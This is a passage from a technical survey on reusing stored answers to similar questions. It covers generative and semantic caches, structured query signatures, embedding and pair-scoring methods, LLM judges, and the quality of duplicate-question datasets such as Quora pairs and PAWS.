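Pointers rely on the asker to mark the replaceable part of a question. *Generative Caching for Structurally Similar Prompts and Responses* (Chakraborty, Nath and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a language model to infer that part from examples. The system, GenCache, groups similar requests with the answers a model gave. Once a group has four examples, a language model looks for the pattern that connects requests to answers and writes a short program that picks out the words that change and inserts them in a new answer. Another model checks the program on the same examples, and by default GenCache keeps the program if at least half of its outputs are right.

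The test of GenCache used 10,000 shopping requests, each naming an item and a maximum price. When only the item and price varied, GenCache answered 98% of requests from its store, and 98% of those answers were correct. When the phrasing varied too, it answered 84% from its store, and 92% of those answers were correct. A language model marked the answers, and people checked 5% of its marking.

No two requests in the test had the same answer, so any reuse of a stored answer was an error. An exact-match cache reused nothing. A widely used semantic cache reused an old answer for about nine requests in ten and was wrong every time, but this result reflects the test's design more than the quality of semantic caches.

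GenCache infers from a handful of examples that a pattern will hold, but the next request may break it. For example, one of its programs extracted "it in black" as the item from "want a wireless headphone. need it in black". An unopened pointer avoids this risk because the worker never saw the item, so the action can't depend on it. Deleting each GenCache program after its first reported error raised the share of correct answers from 92% to 96% on the requests with varied phrasing, but the share answered from the store fell from 84% to 68%.

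Chakraborty and colleagues also tried the method on 298 real faults in Microsoft's cloud services. An exact-match cache alone supplied 34% of the responses the diagnostic system needed, and adding GenCache raised this to 55%. Three diagnoses failed because a reused response led to the wrong troubleshooting document. The system only looked for causes and changed nothing, so these errors did no damage.

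### Rewriting a question so that it stands alone

"What about a soccer field?" is useless as a key because its meaning depends on the question before it. In language processing, rewriting a text so that it means the same on its own is called decontextualisation. Here the result might be "What is the area of a soccer field in square metres?" In the taxonomy's version of this exchange, the worker does something similar by hand, responding to the follow-up by asking "What is the length of a soccer field?", which anyone can answer without the earlier conversation.

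Rewriting questions to be self-contained prevents false matches between questions that merely look alike, such as "Is it open on Sundays?" asked about a museum and about a library. It also produces more matches, because a self-contained question can be stored without the notes and sub-answers around it. This second benefit applies only to finished answers, because a worker's next action still depends on how far the work has got. The rewriting doesn't help with differences in phrasing: two wordings of the same multiplication are already self-contained and still don't match.

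A rewriter can't supply information that the context doesn't contain. In *Semantic Caching for OLAP via LLM-Based Query Canonicalization* (2026), Bindschaedler gave a language model 12 questions about business data with phrases like "last month" but no current date. The model interpreted two of them correctly. This was a harsh test, since the missing date was the whole difficulty, but all ten wrong interpretations were well-formed, so a check for missing or malformed dates wouldn't have caught them. A system that records the date with every question avoids much of the problem. It can also distinguish answers that will go out of date, such as one about "the last 30 days", from answers that will last, such as one about the first quarter of 2024.

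Rewriting can also lose distinctions. To make "Why did Art eat fruit for dessert?" stand alone, the rewriter has to decide whether the asker meant "rather than ice cream" or "rather than chocolate", and a wrong guess produces a question the asker didn't intend. A rewriter that changed "forbid" to "not allow" would merge two wordings that survey respondents answer differently. It therefore makes sense to keep the original question and its context with the rewritten version so that a person can compare them.

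### Translating a question into fields

A more thorough approach is to turn each question into a form with fixed fields, which removes differences in phrasing too. Bindschaedler built a cache of this kind for dashboards, where people ask for totals and other summaries of large tables. For every request, it fills in a "signature" with the quantity to compute, the grouping, any filters, the time window, and any sorting or limit on the results. "Show total revenue by region for electronics in Q1 2024" becomes:

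- quantity: sum of the sales amount
- grouped by: region
- filter: product category = electronics
- time window: from 1 January 2024 up to, but not including, 1 April 2024

A request for the same figures in SQL, a database language, gives the same signature. A language model translates the English requests, and an ordinary program translates the SQL. The cache puts the fields in a standard order and, by default, reuses a result only if every field matches.

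The main test used 45 questions, each in 21 SQL versions and 10 English ones, or 1,395 requests in all. The cache found a stored result for 82% of them, compared with 28% for a cache that matched the text and 56% for one that compared the grammatical structure of the SQL. Neither it nor the caches it was compared with made any false matches, so this test gives little evidence about safety.

The model often mistranslated harder questions. It translated only 44% of 63 deliberately ambiguous questions correctly, and 51% of 150 questions that people had written for another benchmark. When a question mentioned an "area", which could mean a small zone or a whole borough, it was right 3 times out of 12. If it turns a question about boroughs into a signature for zones, that signature will match every field of a stored result for zones, and the user will get the wrong figures. The exact comparison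 guarantees only that the signatures agree, so the translation has to get the meaning right.

The cache therefore prompts the model for a confidence score and bypasses the store when the score is low. With a minimum score of 0.5, the cache accepted 36.5% of the ambiguous questions, and the model had translated 76.9% of those correctly. With a minimum of 0.9, the cache accepted only eight, all of which the model had translated correctly.

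Fields also make some one-way reuse easy to verify. If the store holds sales for each month, the cache can add three months together to answer a question about the quarter, but it can't split a quarterly total back into months. The monthly figures logically entail the quarterly one, and a program can confirm this from the signatures. Combining months works for sums, counts, minimums and maximums, but the cache doesn't do it for averages, because the average of three monthly averages is generally not the average for the quarter. On a set of questions designed around hierarchies such as months within quarters, these derivations and a similar one for filters raised the share answered from the store from 37% to 80%, again with no false matches.

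Structured keys can also be used in the middle of a process. *SemanticALLI* (Chillara, Kline and colleagues, 2026) describes a dashboard-building system at the marketing company PMG that first turns a request into a specification of what to show, then turns the specification into code for the charts. The researchers filled the store with the earlier half of 1,000 real requests and tested on the later half. None of the 500 test requests exactly matched a stored one, though 38.7% had embeddings close enough to count as a match. At the chart stage, 83% of the 4,841 lookups matched exactly.

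These two rates aren't directly comparable, since each request led to nearly ten lookups at the chart stage and dashboards tend to use the same few kinds of chart. Chillara and colleagues also measured how often the system reused something, not whether the dashboards were right. Still, their result suggests that the lower steps of a process can repeat often even when the requests at the top are new. The same may be true of a question tree, although a match in the bottom layer saves only one worker.

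Both systems depend on an agreed vocabulary. PMG keeps a separate store for each client because clients name their measures differently. Bindschaedler's signature can't represent many common database operations, and only 14% of the queries in one standard benchmark fitted it. Some questions in a tree would suit a form, such as those about arithmetic or the size of a field. Choosing the form's fields is much harder for Ought's task of explaining why a character in a book did something. A form with fields for only the character and the act would wrongly match a question about the character's motives to one about why the author wrote the scene.

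## Finding similar stored questions and scoring each pair

Questions about a character's motives don't fit a form with fixed fields, so a program has to compare them as ordinary text. Most systems do this in two stages. First the program quickly searches all the stored questions for a few candidates. Then it compares the new question with each candidate more carefully and gives each pair a score, often the probability that the two mean the same.

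A model that reads the new question alongside each stored one is too slow for a very large store. According to *Sentence-BERT* (2019), such a model would need over 50 hours to find the closest match among 40 million questions on Quora. With embeddings computed in advance, the same search takes a few milliseconds.

Suppose a worker asks "What is the area of a soccer field in square metres?" and the store holds these two questions among thousands of others:

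- "How many square metres does a soccer field cover?", with the answer 7,140
- "What is the area of a football field in square metres?", which an American worker took to mean American football and answered with 5,351

The program should reuse the first answer and not the second.

### Searching by shared words

The simplest search counts the words two questions have in common:

overlap = different words in both questions / different words in either question

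The new question and the football question use 12 different words between them and share 10, so their overlap is 0.83. The new question and its true rewording share only 5 of 15, an overlap of 0.33, so the football question wrongly ranks well above the rewording.

Search engines improve on this by giving rare words more weight. A common weight is log(N/n), where N is the number of stored questions and n is the number that contain the word. In a store of 100,000 questions, a word that appears in half of them gets a weight of 0.3 (in base 10), and a word that appears in 100 gets a weight of 3. "Soccer" might then count ten times as much as "is". But "area" is fairly rare too, and only the football question shares it with the new one, so the football question may still come first.

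The wrong order does little harm as long as both questions reach the shortlist, because the second stage can still reject the football question. But the second stage can't recover a question that the search left out, so the first stage needs high recall. Word overlap fails when a rewording shares no words with the original, as with "How tall is Mont Blanc?" and "What altitude does the highest peak in the Alps reach?"

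### One embedding for each question

Embeddings can bring such questions together because they represent meaning as well as wording. The usual measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, q for the new question and s for a stored one:

cosine(q, s) = (q · s) / (‖q‖ ‖s‖)

The top line is the sum of the products of matching numbers in the two lists. The bottom line is the product of the two lists' lengths, where a length is the square root of the sum of the squared numbers. The cosine is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The invented embeddings for "How tall is Mont Blanc?" (0.80, 0.10) and "What is the height of Mont Blanc?" (0.79, 0.12) have a cosine of almost exactly 1. "How tall is Mont Blanc?" and "Who first climbed Mont Blanc?" (0.30, 0.70) have a cosine of 0.50.

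An embedding model has to learn which questions belong close together, and most learn it through a contrastive objective. Take a batch of n pairs of equivalent questions, (q₁, p₁) to (qₙ, pₙ). The loss for question qᵢ is

Lᵢ = −log [ exp(cosine(qᵢ, pᵢ)/T) / Σⱼ exp(cosine(qᵢ, pⱼ)/T) ]

where the sum runs over all n partners in the batch and T is a small positive number called the temperature. If qᵢ is much closer to its own partner than to the others, the fraction is near 1 and the loss is near 0. Training changes the model so as to lower the average loss, which pulls equivalent questions together and pushes the rest apart.

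An example with illustrative numbers helps explain why embeddings blur small differences. Suppose T is 0.1 and the soccer question has a cosine of 0.90 with its rewording. If the other two partners in the batch are about unrelated subjects, with cosines of 0.30 and 0.20, the loss is about 0.003 and the model has almost nothing left to learn. If one of them is the football question, with a cosine of 0.88, the loss rises to 0.60. A random batch seldom contains such a near miss, so the model can achieve a low loss by recognising topics alone. Developers therefore often add near misses on purpose.

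Better training can't remove the problem entirely, because the program makes each question's embedding from that question alone. That one list of numbers has to record the subject, quantity, unit, kind of field and anything else that might matter in any later comparison.

Han, Shi and Tsui (2025), in *Enhancing semantical text understanding with fine-tuned large language models*, tested SimCSE, an embedding model based on contrastive learning, on 404,290 pairs of Quora questions that people had labelled as duplicates or not. It found 99.8% of the duplicates, but its precision was only 44.2%. As 37% of the pairs were duplicates, SimCSE must have matched about 83% of all pairs. A stricter threshold would have raised its precision, but a model that mainly recognises topics would also match too many of these pairs, because the two questions are often about the same topic.

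### Several embeddings for each question

A single embedding loses more detail as the text gets longer. *MVR-cache* (Noshad, Zheng and Wu, 2026) gives the example of a request to say whether a review of a crime drama is friendly. The review was positive, but the stored request with the closest embedding contained a negative review of the same kind of drama, because the embeddings captured the subject of the reviews but not their opinions.

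MVR-cache cuts each text into segments and gives every segment its own embedding. To compare text x with text y, it finds the best match in y for each segment of x and adds up the cosines:

MaxSim(x, y) = Σₜ maxₛ cosine(xₜ, yₛ)

In one of the paper's examples, a new request has two segments, a stored one has three, and the cosines are:

| | Stored segment 1 | Stored segment 2 | Stored segment 3 |
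|---|---|---|---|
| New segment 1 | 0.01 | 0.83 | 0.02 |
| New segment 2 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.01 |

Adding the highest figure in each row gives MaxSim(new, stored) = 0.83 + 0.80 = 1.63. Adding the highest in each column gives MaxSim(stored, new) = 0.05 + 0.83 + 0.02 = 0.90. MVR-cache divides each total by its number of segments and takes the average:

½ × (1.63/2 + 0.90/3) = 0.56

The average is low because two of the stored segments resemble nothing in the new request. Noshad and colleagues wanted a low score in such cases because they were looking for requests that match in both directions. For human answers, the one-way figure of 1.63/2, or about 0.82, may be more useful. It is high whenever the stored question covers everything in the new one, even if it also asks for more, and the stored answer can then often be reused. But the extra segment may be a condition. "Is the museum open, if it's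 a public holiday?" covers every word of "Is the museum open?", but its answer applies only to public holidays.

In experiments by Noshad and colleagues, the averaged score did slightly better than the one-way score. However, they counted a match as correct only if a language model gave identical answers to both requests, so they gave no credit for reusing a broader answer.

A small model chooses the punctuation marks at which to split each request into segments. It learns by trial and error from 3,000 requests per dataset, with a higher reward when the similarity scores agree better with whether the answers match. To save time, MVR-cache first finds 20 candidates using one embedding per request, then compares segments only for those. On one dataset of reworded questions, nearest-neighbour recall was 17.9% with this shortlist and 18.3% when segments were compared across the whole store, so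 the shortlist explains very little of the low recall.

Noshad and colleagues report that MVR-cache answered up to 37% more requests from the store than a leading single-embedding cache, under the same limit on errors. The 37% gain is puzzling because it comes from a dataset of short web searches, which the model cut into an average of only 1.01 segments. When both texts have one segment, the measure is the ordinary cosine. Segments are a more convincing explanation for gains on longer texts. For example, one request of about 10,000 tokens (words or parts of words) was about an electricity project called CASA 1000. The single-embedding cache matched it with a request about solar water heating, while MVR-cache found another about CASA 1000. The questions in a question tree are short, so segments would probably help most with the notes and sub-answers around them.

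### Reading both questions together

In the second stage, a pair scorer receives the new question and one candidate as a single text, with a marker between them. The model recomputes its representation of each word using all the other words in both questions. It can therefore match "area" with "area", "metres" with "metres", and "soccer" with "football". If the questions differ in one detail, that detail is then the only mismatch, even if it was only a small part of the embedding.

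Negation is a similar case. "Which planets have moons?" and "Which planets have no moons?" are about the same subject and share four words, so their embeddings are likely to be close. A model that processes both questions together can detect that "no" has no counterpart in the first, but it still has to learn from labelled pairs that an unmatched "no" matters more than an unmatched "please".

The last step turns the model's output, a number z, into a probability:

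p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

An output of 2 gives a probability of 0.88, and an output of −2 gives 0.12. For training, each pair has a label y, which is 1 for equivalent questions and 0 for different ones, and the loss is

L = −[ y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p) ]

For two questions with different meanings, the loss (using natural logarithms) is 2.3 if the model assigns a probability of 0.9 that they mean the same, but only 0.11 if it assigns 0.1, so confident mistakes change the model most.

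Joint reading can't be done in advance, because the result depends on both questions. The 50 hours for 40 million Quora questions work out to about 4.5 milliseconds per pair. At that speed, 20 candidates take less than a tenth of a second, and a store of 10,000 questions takes 45 seconds. A chatbot's users wouldn't wait that long, but it is short compared with a worker's 15 minutes, so a small store of human answers could do without the first stage. The question-answering system in *Identifying the Question Similarity of Regulatory Documents in the Pharmaceutical Industry* does without it and compares each new question with every stored one.

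The two-stage design has a long history. In the 2000s, researchers who searched archives of answered questions borrowed a method from machine translation. Their programs used pairs of similar questions to learn how likely one word was to stand in for another, so "tall" in one question could count as a partial match for "height" in the other. Siamese networks later replaced these word probabilities with embeddings, using the same neural network to encode each question separately. BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, made models that process both questions together much more accurate. A year later, *Sentence-BERT* used BERT in a Siamese network to produce embeddings that could be compared quickly by cosine similarity.

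### Scores on Quora's question pairs

Han and colleagues compared several designs on the Quora pairs. Some were language models that were given two questions followed by "Are they duplicates?" and had to reply yes or no. The best was a version of LLaMA-7B that the researchers had trained further on 100,000 labelled pairs. Meta released LLaMA-7B, which has 7 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), in 2023.

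| Model | How it compares questions | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCSE | separate embeddings | 44.2% | 99.8% | 53.3% |
| LLaMA-33B | prompt with five examples | 50.4% | 48.4% | 63.4% |
| Alpaca-65B | prompt | 58.6% | 72.9% | 71.0% |
| LLaMA-7B, trained on Quora pairs | prompt after training | 83.6% | 86.4% | 88.7% |

The further training used a cheap method called low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original model alone and learns a small correction. If a layer normally multiplies its input x by a table of numbers W, the adapted layer computes

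h = Wx + ABx

where A and B are two narrow tables. For a W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, W holds about 16.8 million numbers, while the setting that Han and colleagues used needs only 65,536 for A and B together, or 0.4% as many. Training on one set of 100,000 pairs took about 66 hours on a single processor.

We can infer little about current models from the weak scores of the untrained ones. Without examples, LLaMA-7B had an accuracy of 0.18%, while a program that always answered "no" would have scored 63%. The model probably hardly ever gave a usable yes or no. LLaMA-7B is an early model, and later ones follow such instructions much more reliably.

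Han and colleagues also report a gain of about three points over their earlier Siamese network, but this comparison is uncertain. They give precision and recall of about 82% and an accuracy of 83.3% for the earlier model. These figures are consistent only if about 46% of the pairs were duplicates, but 37% of the pairs in the dataset are duplicates.

Their results also illustrate how much a score depends on the test. Researchers often combine precision and recall into one number, F1:

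F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The trained LLaMA-7B had an F1 of 84.9% on held-back parts of the labelled data. On GLUE, a public benchmark with its own set of Quora pairs, F1 dropped to 71.9%, even though accuracy was slightly higher at 89.1%. Given these two figures, duplicates can have made up at most a quarter of the GLUE pairs. When duplicates are rarer, the same rate of false matches among non-duplicates lowers precision more. A larger, 70-billion-parameter model reached 90.3% accuracy and an F1 of 74.4% on GLUE.

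*R-DEIM Net* (Pushp, Prajapati and Sarma, 2026) describes a much smaller model, with 76 million parameters, that does about as well and combines features of both stages. The model encodes each question separately but keeps a list of numbers for every word, then makes a table of how similar each word in one question is to each word in the other. Small filters scan this table for patterns, such as a run of matching words with one gap. A second part of the model generates a short explanation of how the questions are related, and the numbers it computes while doing so also feed into the score. Training gave non-duplicates twice the weight of duplicates, to discourage false matches.

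R-DEIM Net was 90.1% accurate on held-back Quora pairs, compared with about 88.5% without the part that writes explanations. The model learned to write explanations from examples that another language model had produced. These might help someone checking a match by hand, but Pushp and colleagues don't claim that the explanations give the real reason for a score.

Accuracy on Quora pairs has hardly changed for years. Pushp and colleagues list a group of BERT models from 2020 at 90.5%, slightly above both R-DEIM Net and the 70-billion-parameter model. The three results come from different tests, so their order means little. Label errors may partly explain why all three stay near 90%. A model can also score well on Quora pairs and still have serious weaknesses. R-DEIM Net was only 53% accurate on another dataset, built from pairs that share many words but differ in meaning.

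### Asking a language model to judge

A general language model can also score pairs without special training. Han and colleagues ask it a version of "Are these the same question?", but a designer could instead ask "Does this stored answer fully answer the new question?"

The second prompt fits reuse better because it includes the stored answer. A judge given only the questions should label "Who is coming to dinner?" and "Is Ann coming to dinner?" as different, but a judge also given the stored guest list can approve it for the second question. The answer may also contain details that the stored question left out, such as a unit or a date, and including it reveals fragments, such as "Ann", that make sense only with the stored question.

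*Asynchronous Verified Semantic Caching for Tiered LLM Architectures* (Singh, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge of this kind used at Apple. The judge receives the new question, the stored question and the stored answer. It is instructed to check that the two questions have the same purpose, that their names, places, times and quantities match, and that the answer isn't out of date or personal to someone else. It then approves or rejects the reuse. In a trial on 100 pairs whose embeddings were fairly close but not close enough for automatic reuse, Claude Opus 4.5's decisions matched the human labels on 99.

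That is a good result, but the sample is small and the true rate of disagreement could still be around 5%. The main experiments used the benchmark's own labels instead of the judge, so they estimate how the cache would perform with a judge that always agrees with those labels. Singh and colleagues describe "Was anyone successful in the lottery last night?" and "Anybody win the lottery last night?" as clearly interchangeable. The two questions mean the same, but yesterday's answer to one is wrong for the other today. The judge can catch this only if it is also given the time of each question.

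Showing the judge the stored answer may lead it to assess whether the answer looks right instead of whether it belongs to the new question. Suppose the new question is "What is 300 * 5091?" and the stored answer, from "What is 300 * 5019?", is 1505700. The number is about the right size and ends in two zeros, so a judge that doesn't do the multiplication may approve it. Comparing only the questions would draw attention to the swapped digits. To reduce this risk, the judge could list the differences between the questions before it sees the answer, and then decide whether the answer still applies.

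*Similarity Is Not Validity* (2026), a paper on protecting caches from planted entries, sets up judges with and without the stored answer, the comparison needed to measure the effect of showing it. The paper also turns verdicts into graded scores. One judge's score is based on ten votes. Another's is the logarithm of the model's probability for the word "UNSAFE" minus the logarithm of its probability for "SAFE". Probabilities of 0.1 for "UNSAFE" and 0.9 for "SAFE" would give −2.2, and equal probabilities would give 0.

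Another check compares answers instead of asking a model whether the questions match. *LaCache* (2026) describes a cache that stores a short code for the opening words of each answer. When a new question seems to match an old one, a language model writes the opening of a new answer, and the cache reuses the stored answer only if the two openings have the same code. If a person wrote the stored answers, a program could have a language model draft answers to both questions and compare the drafts. The drafts wouldn't need to be good enough to give to anyone, as long as they differed when the questions did. The method would still wrongly match different questions that have the same answer, such as who was US president in 1978 and who was US president in 1979.

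A judge can be useful even when it rejects a match. *Semantic Caching and Intent-Driven Context Optimization* (Singh, 2026) describes a system at another company, CoreOps AI, that answers questions about stock by writing and running code. It uses a language model to check whether any of the five closest stored questions is equivalent to the new one. In one example, the stored question asked for the total stock value of item ITEM-001-BB0 at Plant-A, and the new one asked for that of ITEM-001-NN0 at Plant-B. Their embeddings had a similarity of 0.89. The model classified them as not equivalent and listed the two values that had changed. The system then reused the plan for finding the answer, with the new item and plant filled in.

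The same approach would suit a question tree, where a worker's way of breaking up a question can be worth reusing even if the answer isn't. But a score designed to find reusable plans is poorly suited to deciding whether to reuse an answer. Singh's system raises the similarity score of questions that differ only in location. This makes sense for reusing a plan, but reusing a stock value from another location would be dangerous. The system caps the raised scores just below the threshold for returning a stored answer unchanged.

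Over three months, the system handled 10,247 questions. It returned a stored answer for 23% of them, and 98.7% of those answers were correct. It adapted a stored plan for 44%, with 95.2% correct, and started from scratch for the rest, with 91.4% correct. These figures don't measure the language model's judgement separately, and familiar questions may have been easier.

### The soccer field and the football field

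The worker's question about the area of a soccer field might pass through the two stages as follows. The word overlaps are calculated from the questions, and the other scores are illustrative.

| Score against the new question | "What is the area of a football field in square metres?" | "How many square metres does a soccer field cover?" |
|---|---|---|
| Stage one: word overlap | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| Stage one: cosine of embeddings | 0.94 | 0.90 |
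| Stage two: probability of equivalence | 0.15 | 0.96 |

Both candidates reach the shortlist, and the football question, which is the wrong match, ranks higher on both measures. The pair scorer reverses the order because the only words that don't match in the football question are the ones that name the field. The rewording shares only five words with the new question, but it has a counterpart for each part of the request.

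This works only if the scorer treats football and soccer as different games. In British English a football field is a soccer field, so a scorer trained mainly on British questions might give the wrong pair 0.95. A judge who saw the stored answer wouldn't necessarily catch the mistake, because a soccer field can also have an area of 5,351 square metres. The laws of soccer allow fields 90 to 120 metres long and 45 to 90 metres wide, so their areas can range from 4,050 to 10,800 square metres. If the first worker had written "360 feet by 160 feet, including the end zones, or 5,351 square metres", the judge could tell that the answer was about American football.

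## Labelled question pairs and measured error rates

The examples a scorer learned from largely determine whether it treats football and soccer as different games. These examples are usually pairs of questions labelled "same" or "different", and researchers test the scorer on more such pairs. An accuracy figure such as 90% therefore depends on how the annotators understood "same" and which pairs they saw, as well as on the scorer.

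### What a "duplicate" label certifies

The best-known collection is Quora Question Pairs, which the question-and-answer site Quora released in 2017. Its labels mark 37% of the pairs as duplicates. Joshua New, in *Learning to Understand What People Ask on the Internet*, gives the typical example of "Should I learn Python or Java first?" and a wordier version of the same question.

According to Quora's release notes, reproduced in Baselight's *sambit7 first quora dataset*, the first sample had far more duplicates than non-duplicates. Quora therefore added non-duplicate pairs, some of them from lists of "related questions" on similar topics. Quora warns against treating the resulting dataset as representative of what people ask on the site, so the 37% figure doesn't measure how often people repeat a question.

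Some of the labels are also debatable. A copy of the data on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, includes a pair of questions about self-help books that is labelled as a duplicate. One asks which self-help book is the best the other person has read, why, and how it changed their life. The other is "What are the top self help books I should read?" A list of ten titles answers the second question but omits most of what the first asks for. Many studies of duplicate questions define two questions as equivalent if exactly the same answers are adequate for both, and this pair doesn't meet that definition.

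Cache developers nevertheless use Quora's labels to judge whether an answer can be reused. *TweakLLM* (2025) describes a test of a semantic cache in which a returned answer counts as correct if annotators had marked the two questions as duplicates. A cache that returned the ten titles to the first asker would be scored as correct.

Help forums produce labels as a by-product of moderation. On AskUbuntu, a forum for users of the Ubuntu operating system, experienced users close a repeated question by linking it to an older one. CQADupStack is a dataset of such links from a dozen forums. A link is good evidence that the old answer helps the new asker, which is close to the practical definition of sameness. A missing link is much weaker evidence that two questions differ, because perhaps nobody noticed the older one. *On the Importance of Adaptive Data Collection for Extremely Imbalanced Pairwise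 Tasks* (Mussmann, Jia and Liang, 2020) cites a 2016 study by Hoogeveen, Verspoor and Baldwin, which found that forum datasets tend to lack labels for many real duplicates. When a scorer finds an unlabelled duplicate in a test, it appears to have made a false match. A scorer trained on these labels also learns to reject questions it should accept.

A scorer trained on one kind of label may do badly on another. Pushp and colleagues trained a small model on Quora pairs that was 90% accurate on Quora but scored only 52% on CQADupStack. Further training on CQADupStack's forum pairs raised this to 80%. The forums' technical vocabulary and different criteria for duplicates probably each explain part of the gap, but the figures don't separate the two effects.

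Ben Abacha and Demner-Fushman's medical entailment labels apply in only one direction and allow partial answers. A program that treated a labelled pair as if either question's stored answer fully answered the other would reuse too many answers.

### A dataset labelled mostly by models

Labelling hundreds of thousands of pairs by hand is expensive, so recent projects use models for most of the work. *Introducing TrGLUE and SentiTurca* (Altinok, 2025) describes TrQQP, a Turkish counterpart to the Quora data with about 369,000 pairs from six websites. Some of the sites list similar questions, and these lists supplied likely duplicates. For the other sites, a program searched for questions with similar words and then ranked them by their embeddings.

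Altinok translated Quora's English pairs into Turkish, trained a classifier on the translations and used it to score the new pairs. If the classifier gave a probability of at least 0.9 or at most 0.1, its prediction became the provisional label. A language model, Snowflake Arctic, also labelled the pairs, and human annotators started with those on which the two models differed. The annotators saw only the questions, so the models' labels couldn't influence them.

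People judged about 35,000 uncertain pairs and checked another 5,000 that the classifier had been confident about. Models alone produced the other 89% or so of the labels. This process misses any error that both models make confidently, unless the pair is among the 5,000. The classifier also learned from Quora's labels, so some of their looseness has probably carried over into the Turkish labels. Altinok gives the share of duplicates as 37%, but the paper's counts of 149,465 duplicates and 219,329 non-duplicates make it 41%.

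In another part of the same benchmark, made of pairs of news sentences, the labels depend heavily on the annotators' instructions. Exact equivalents are uncommon in Turkish news, so Altinok told annotators to count two sentences as paraphrases if they make the same main claim, even if one adds detail. By this rule, a sentence placing an accident in the morning is a paraphrase of one placing it at 8 in the morning. That may be sensible for news, but a worker who needs the hour of the accident can use only the second sentence.

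### Comparing answers instead of questions

Another way to label a pair is to ask both questions and check whether the answers agree. Noshad and colleagues did this with a language model when they tested their cache. The label then reflects whether the answer to one question can be reused for the other, and asking a model both questions costs very little.

A change of wording can change a model's answer, though, even when the meaning stays the same. In *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025), the accuracy of two language models with 7 billion parameters fell by 6 to 10 percentage points when science questions from school exams were reworded. In the worst case, one model went from 84% to 74%, so its answer must have changed on at least one question in ten. Labels based on that model's answers would have marked those pairs as different. Some of the rewordings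 may have altered the meaning, and larger models may be steadier, but the same problem arises with people, who often disagree even about identical wording. Labels based on answers can also wrongly mark different questions as the same when they happen to share an answer.

A less strict method is to compare the material used to answer each question. *KGCache* (2026) describes a cache for systems that answer questions from a knowledge graph, a database of entities and the relations between them. Whenever the cache matched a new question to an old one, the researchers compared the entities retrieved for each. On one of two sets of questions, the overlap was incomplete at every similarity threshold that produced any matches. Yet with the thresholds they chose, answer quality stayed within 1.2 points of a system without a cache, so requiring complete overlap would have been stricter than necessary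 for these answers.

A model can also judge whether an answer could be reused without anyone writing the answer. *Which Eviction Policy Should an LLM Cache Use?* (2026) describes a judge that had to decide whether a correct, complete answer to the old question would also be correct and complete for the new one. This label applies only from the old question to the new one and excludes partial answers, so the judge would reject the pair about self-help books when the stored question is the one asking for titles. The judge was a small model, Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers also sent 1,931 of the pairs to a second service, which ran a model from the same family. They point out that agreement between the two shows only that the verdicts are consistent, not that they are right.

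### Pairs that share words but not meaning

A scorer can do well on Quora's pairs by relying on shortcuts such as shared vocabulary. Only about 1,000 of the pairs consist of exactly the same words in a different order, and 80% of those are duplicates. A scorer that accepts every such pair is usually right, so training on Quora's pairs does little to teach it that word order matters.

In *PAWS*, Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019) built a dataset to expose this shortcut. Their program labelled each word in a sentence by its type, such as adjective or place name, and swapped words of the same type. They then used a language model to select the most natural result. For example, "Can a bad person become good?" turned into "Can a good person become bad?" Most swaps change the meaning, so the researchers also translated Wikipedia sentences into German and back, which tends to preserve it. Five people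 judged each pair, and the main dataset contains the 108,463 pairs from Quora and Wikipedia on which at least four agreed.

The accuracy of three models on the Quora part shows how much they had relied on shared words:

| Model | Ordinary Quora pairs | Scrambled pairs | Scrambled pairs, after training on about 12,000 of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words, which largely ignores order | 83.2% | 29.0% | 30.0% |
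| DecAtt, which compares words but not their order | 87.8% | 33.3% | 67.4% |
| BERT, which reads both questions together | 90.5% | 33.5% | 85.0% |

About 31% of the scrambled pairs were paraphrases, so a program that accepted every pair would have scored about 31%. BERT scored 33.5%, hardly better. After training on the scrambled pairs, its accuracy on them rose to 85.0%, and it was still 90.5% accurate on ordinary pairs. BERT could learn word order, but the Quora data contained too few examples where word order mattered.

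The test included only pairs on which at least four of the five raters agreed, so it left out disputed pairs that a program reusing answers has to handle. One excluded pair asked why 20th-century music is so different from 21st-century music, and the same with the centuries swapped. Three of the five called the questions different. Logically, if A differs from B then B differs from A, but a worker might well explain one century's music by starting from the other's.

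Newer models don't necessarily do better on PAWS. Training on PAWS pairs raised the accuracy of Pushp and colleagues' 2026 model from 53% to only 69%, whereas BERT had reached at least 85% on both the Quora and Wikipedia parts in 2019. Pushp and colleagues suspect that their model's small filters don't detect when words have swapped places.

Recent evidence on large language models comes from other tests. *PARAPHRASUS* (2024) collects sentence pairs from ten domains and reports that no model or prompt did well on all of them. The best prompt, which simply asked whether the two sentences were paraphrases, had an average error of 20.9%. In some cases, changing a verb from active to passive misled Llama 3 under every prompt. *Surprisal Minimisation over Goal-directed Alternatives Predicts Production Choice in Dialogue* (2026) reports a more favourable result. GPT-4 agreed with human labels on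 98% of 400 items from conversations, compared with 85% for a smaller model trained to detect entailment. Claude Opus 4.5 did about as well as GPT-4 in Apple's small trial. These results suggest that large models have improved a great deal, but neither of the favourable tests used pairs designed to mislead. A high score on PAWS would now be harder to interpret, since its pairs have been public since 2019 and may be in a model's training data.

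A matcher can also make the opposite mistake and reject rewordings that share hardly any words. *Improving Paraphrase Detection with the Adversarial Paraphrasing Task* (2021) describes a dataset of such pairs. A matcher for human answers needs both tests, the earlier one to measure false matches and this one to measure missed matches.

The Quora data contains another shortcut that has nothing to do with language. Mussmann and colleagues cite an earlier study reporting that the number of times a question appears in the dataset helps predict its labels. A scorer could learn to use this count and gain accuracy that it would lose in a real store.

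### Near misses as training examples

The PAWS results suggest training the scorer on many pairs that look alike but differ in meaning. However, these pairs can be mislabelled. When Zhang and colleagues asked people to judge Quora questions with swapped words, a third turned out to be paraphrases. A program that labelled every swap "different" would have mislabelled that third.

Language models now write near misses in bulk, and these have the same problem. In *Omnilingual SONAR* (2026), Llama 3.3 wrote examples for training an embedding model. It gave "Tonight will not be short" as a near miss for "Tonight will be long". Training on this pair pushes apart two sentences that many people would treat as equivalent.

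One safeguard is to check near misses with a slower model. *WebFAQ 2.0* (2026), a multilingual collection of questions and answers, searched for plausible wrong answers to each question and scored 200 candidates with a model that reads the question and answer together. Anyone training on the data can drop candidates with suspiciously high scores, since they may be correct answers. But this also removes the hardest real near misses when the slower model mistakes them for true matches.

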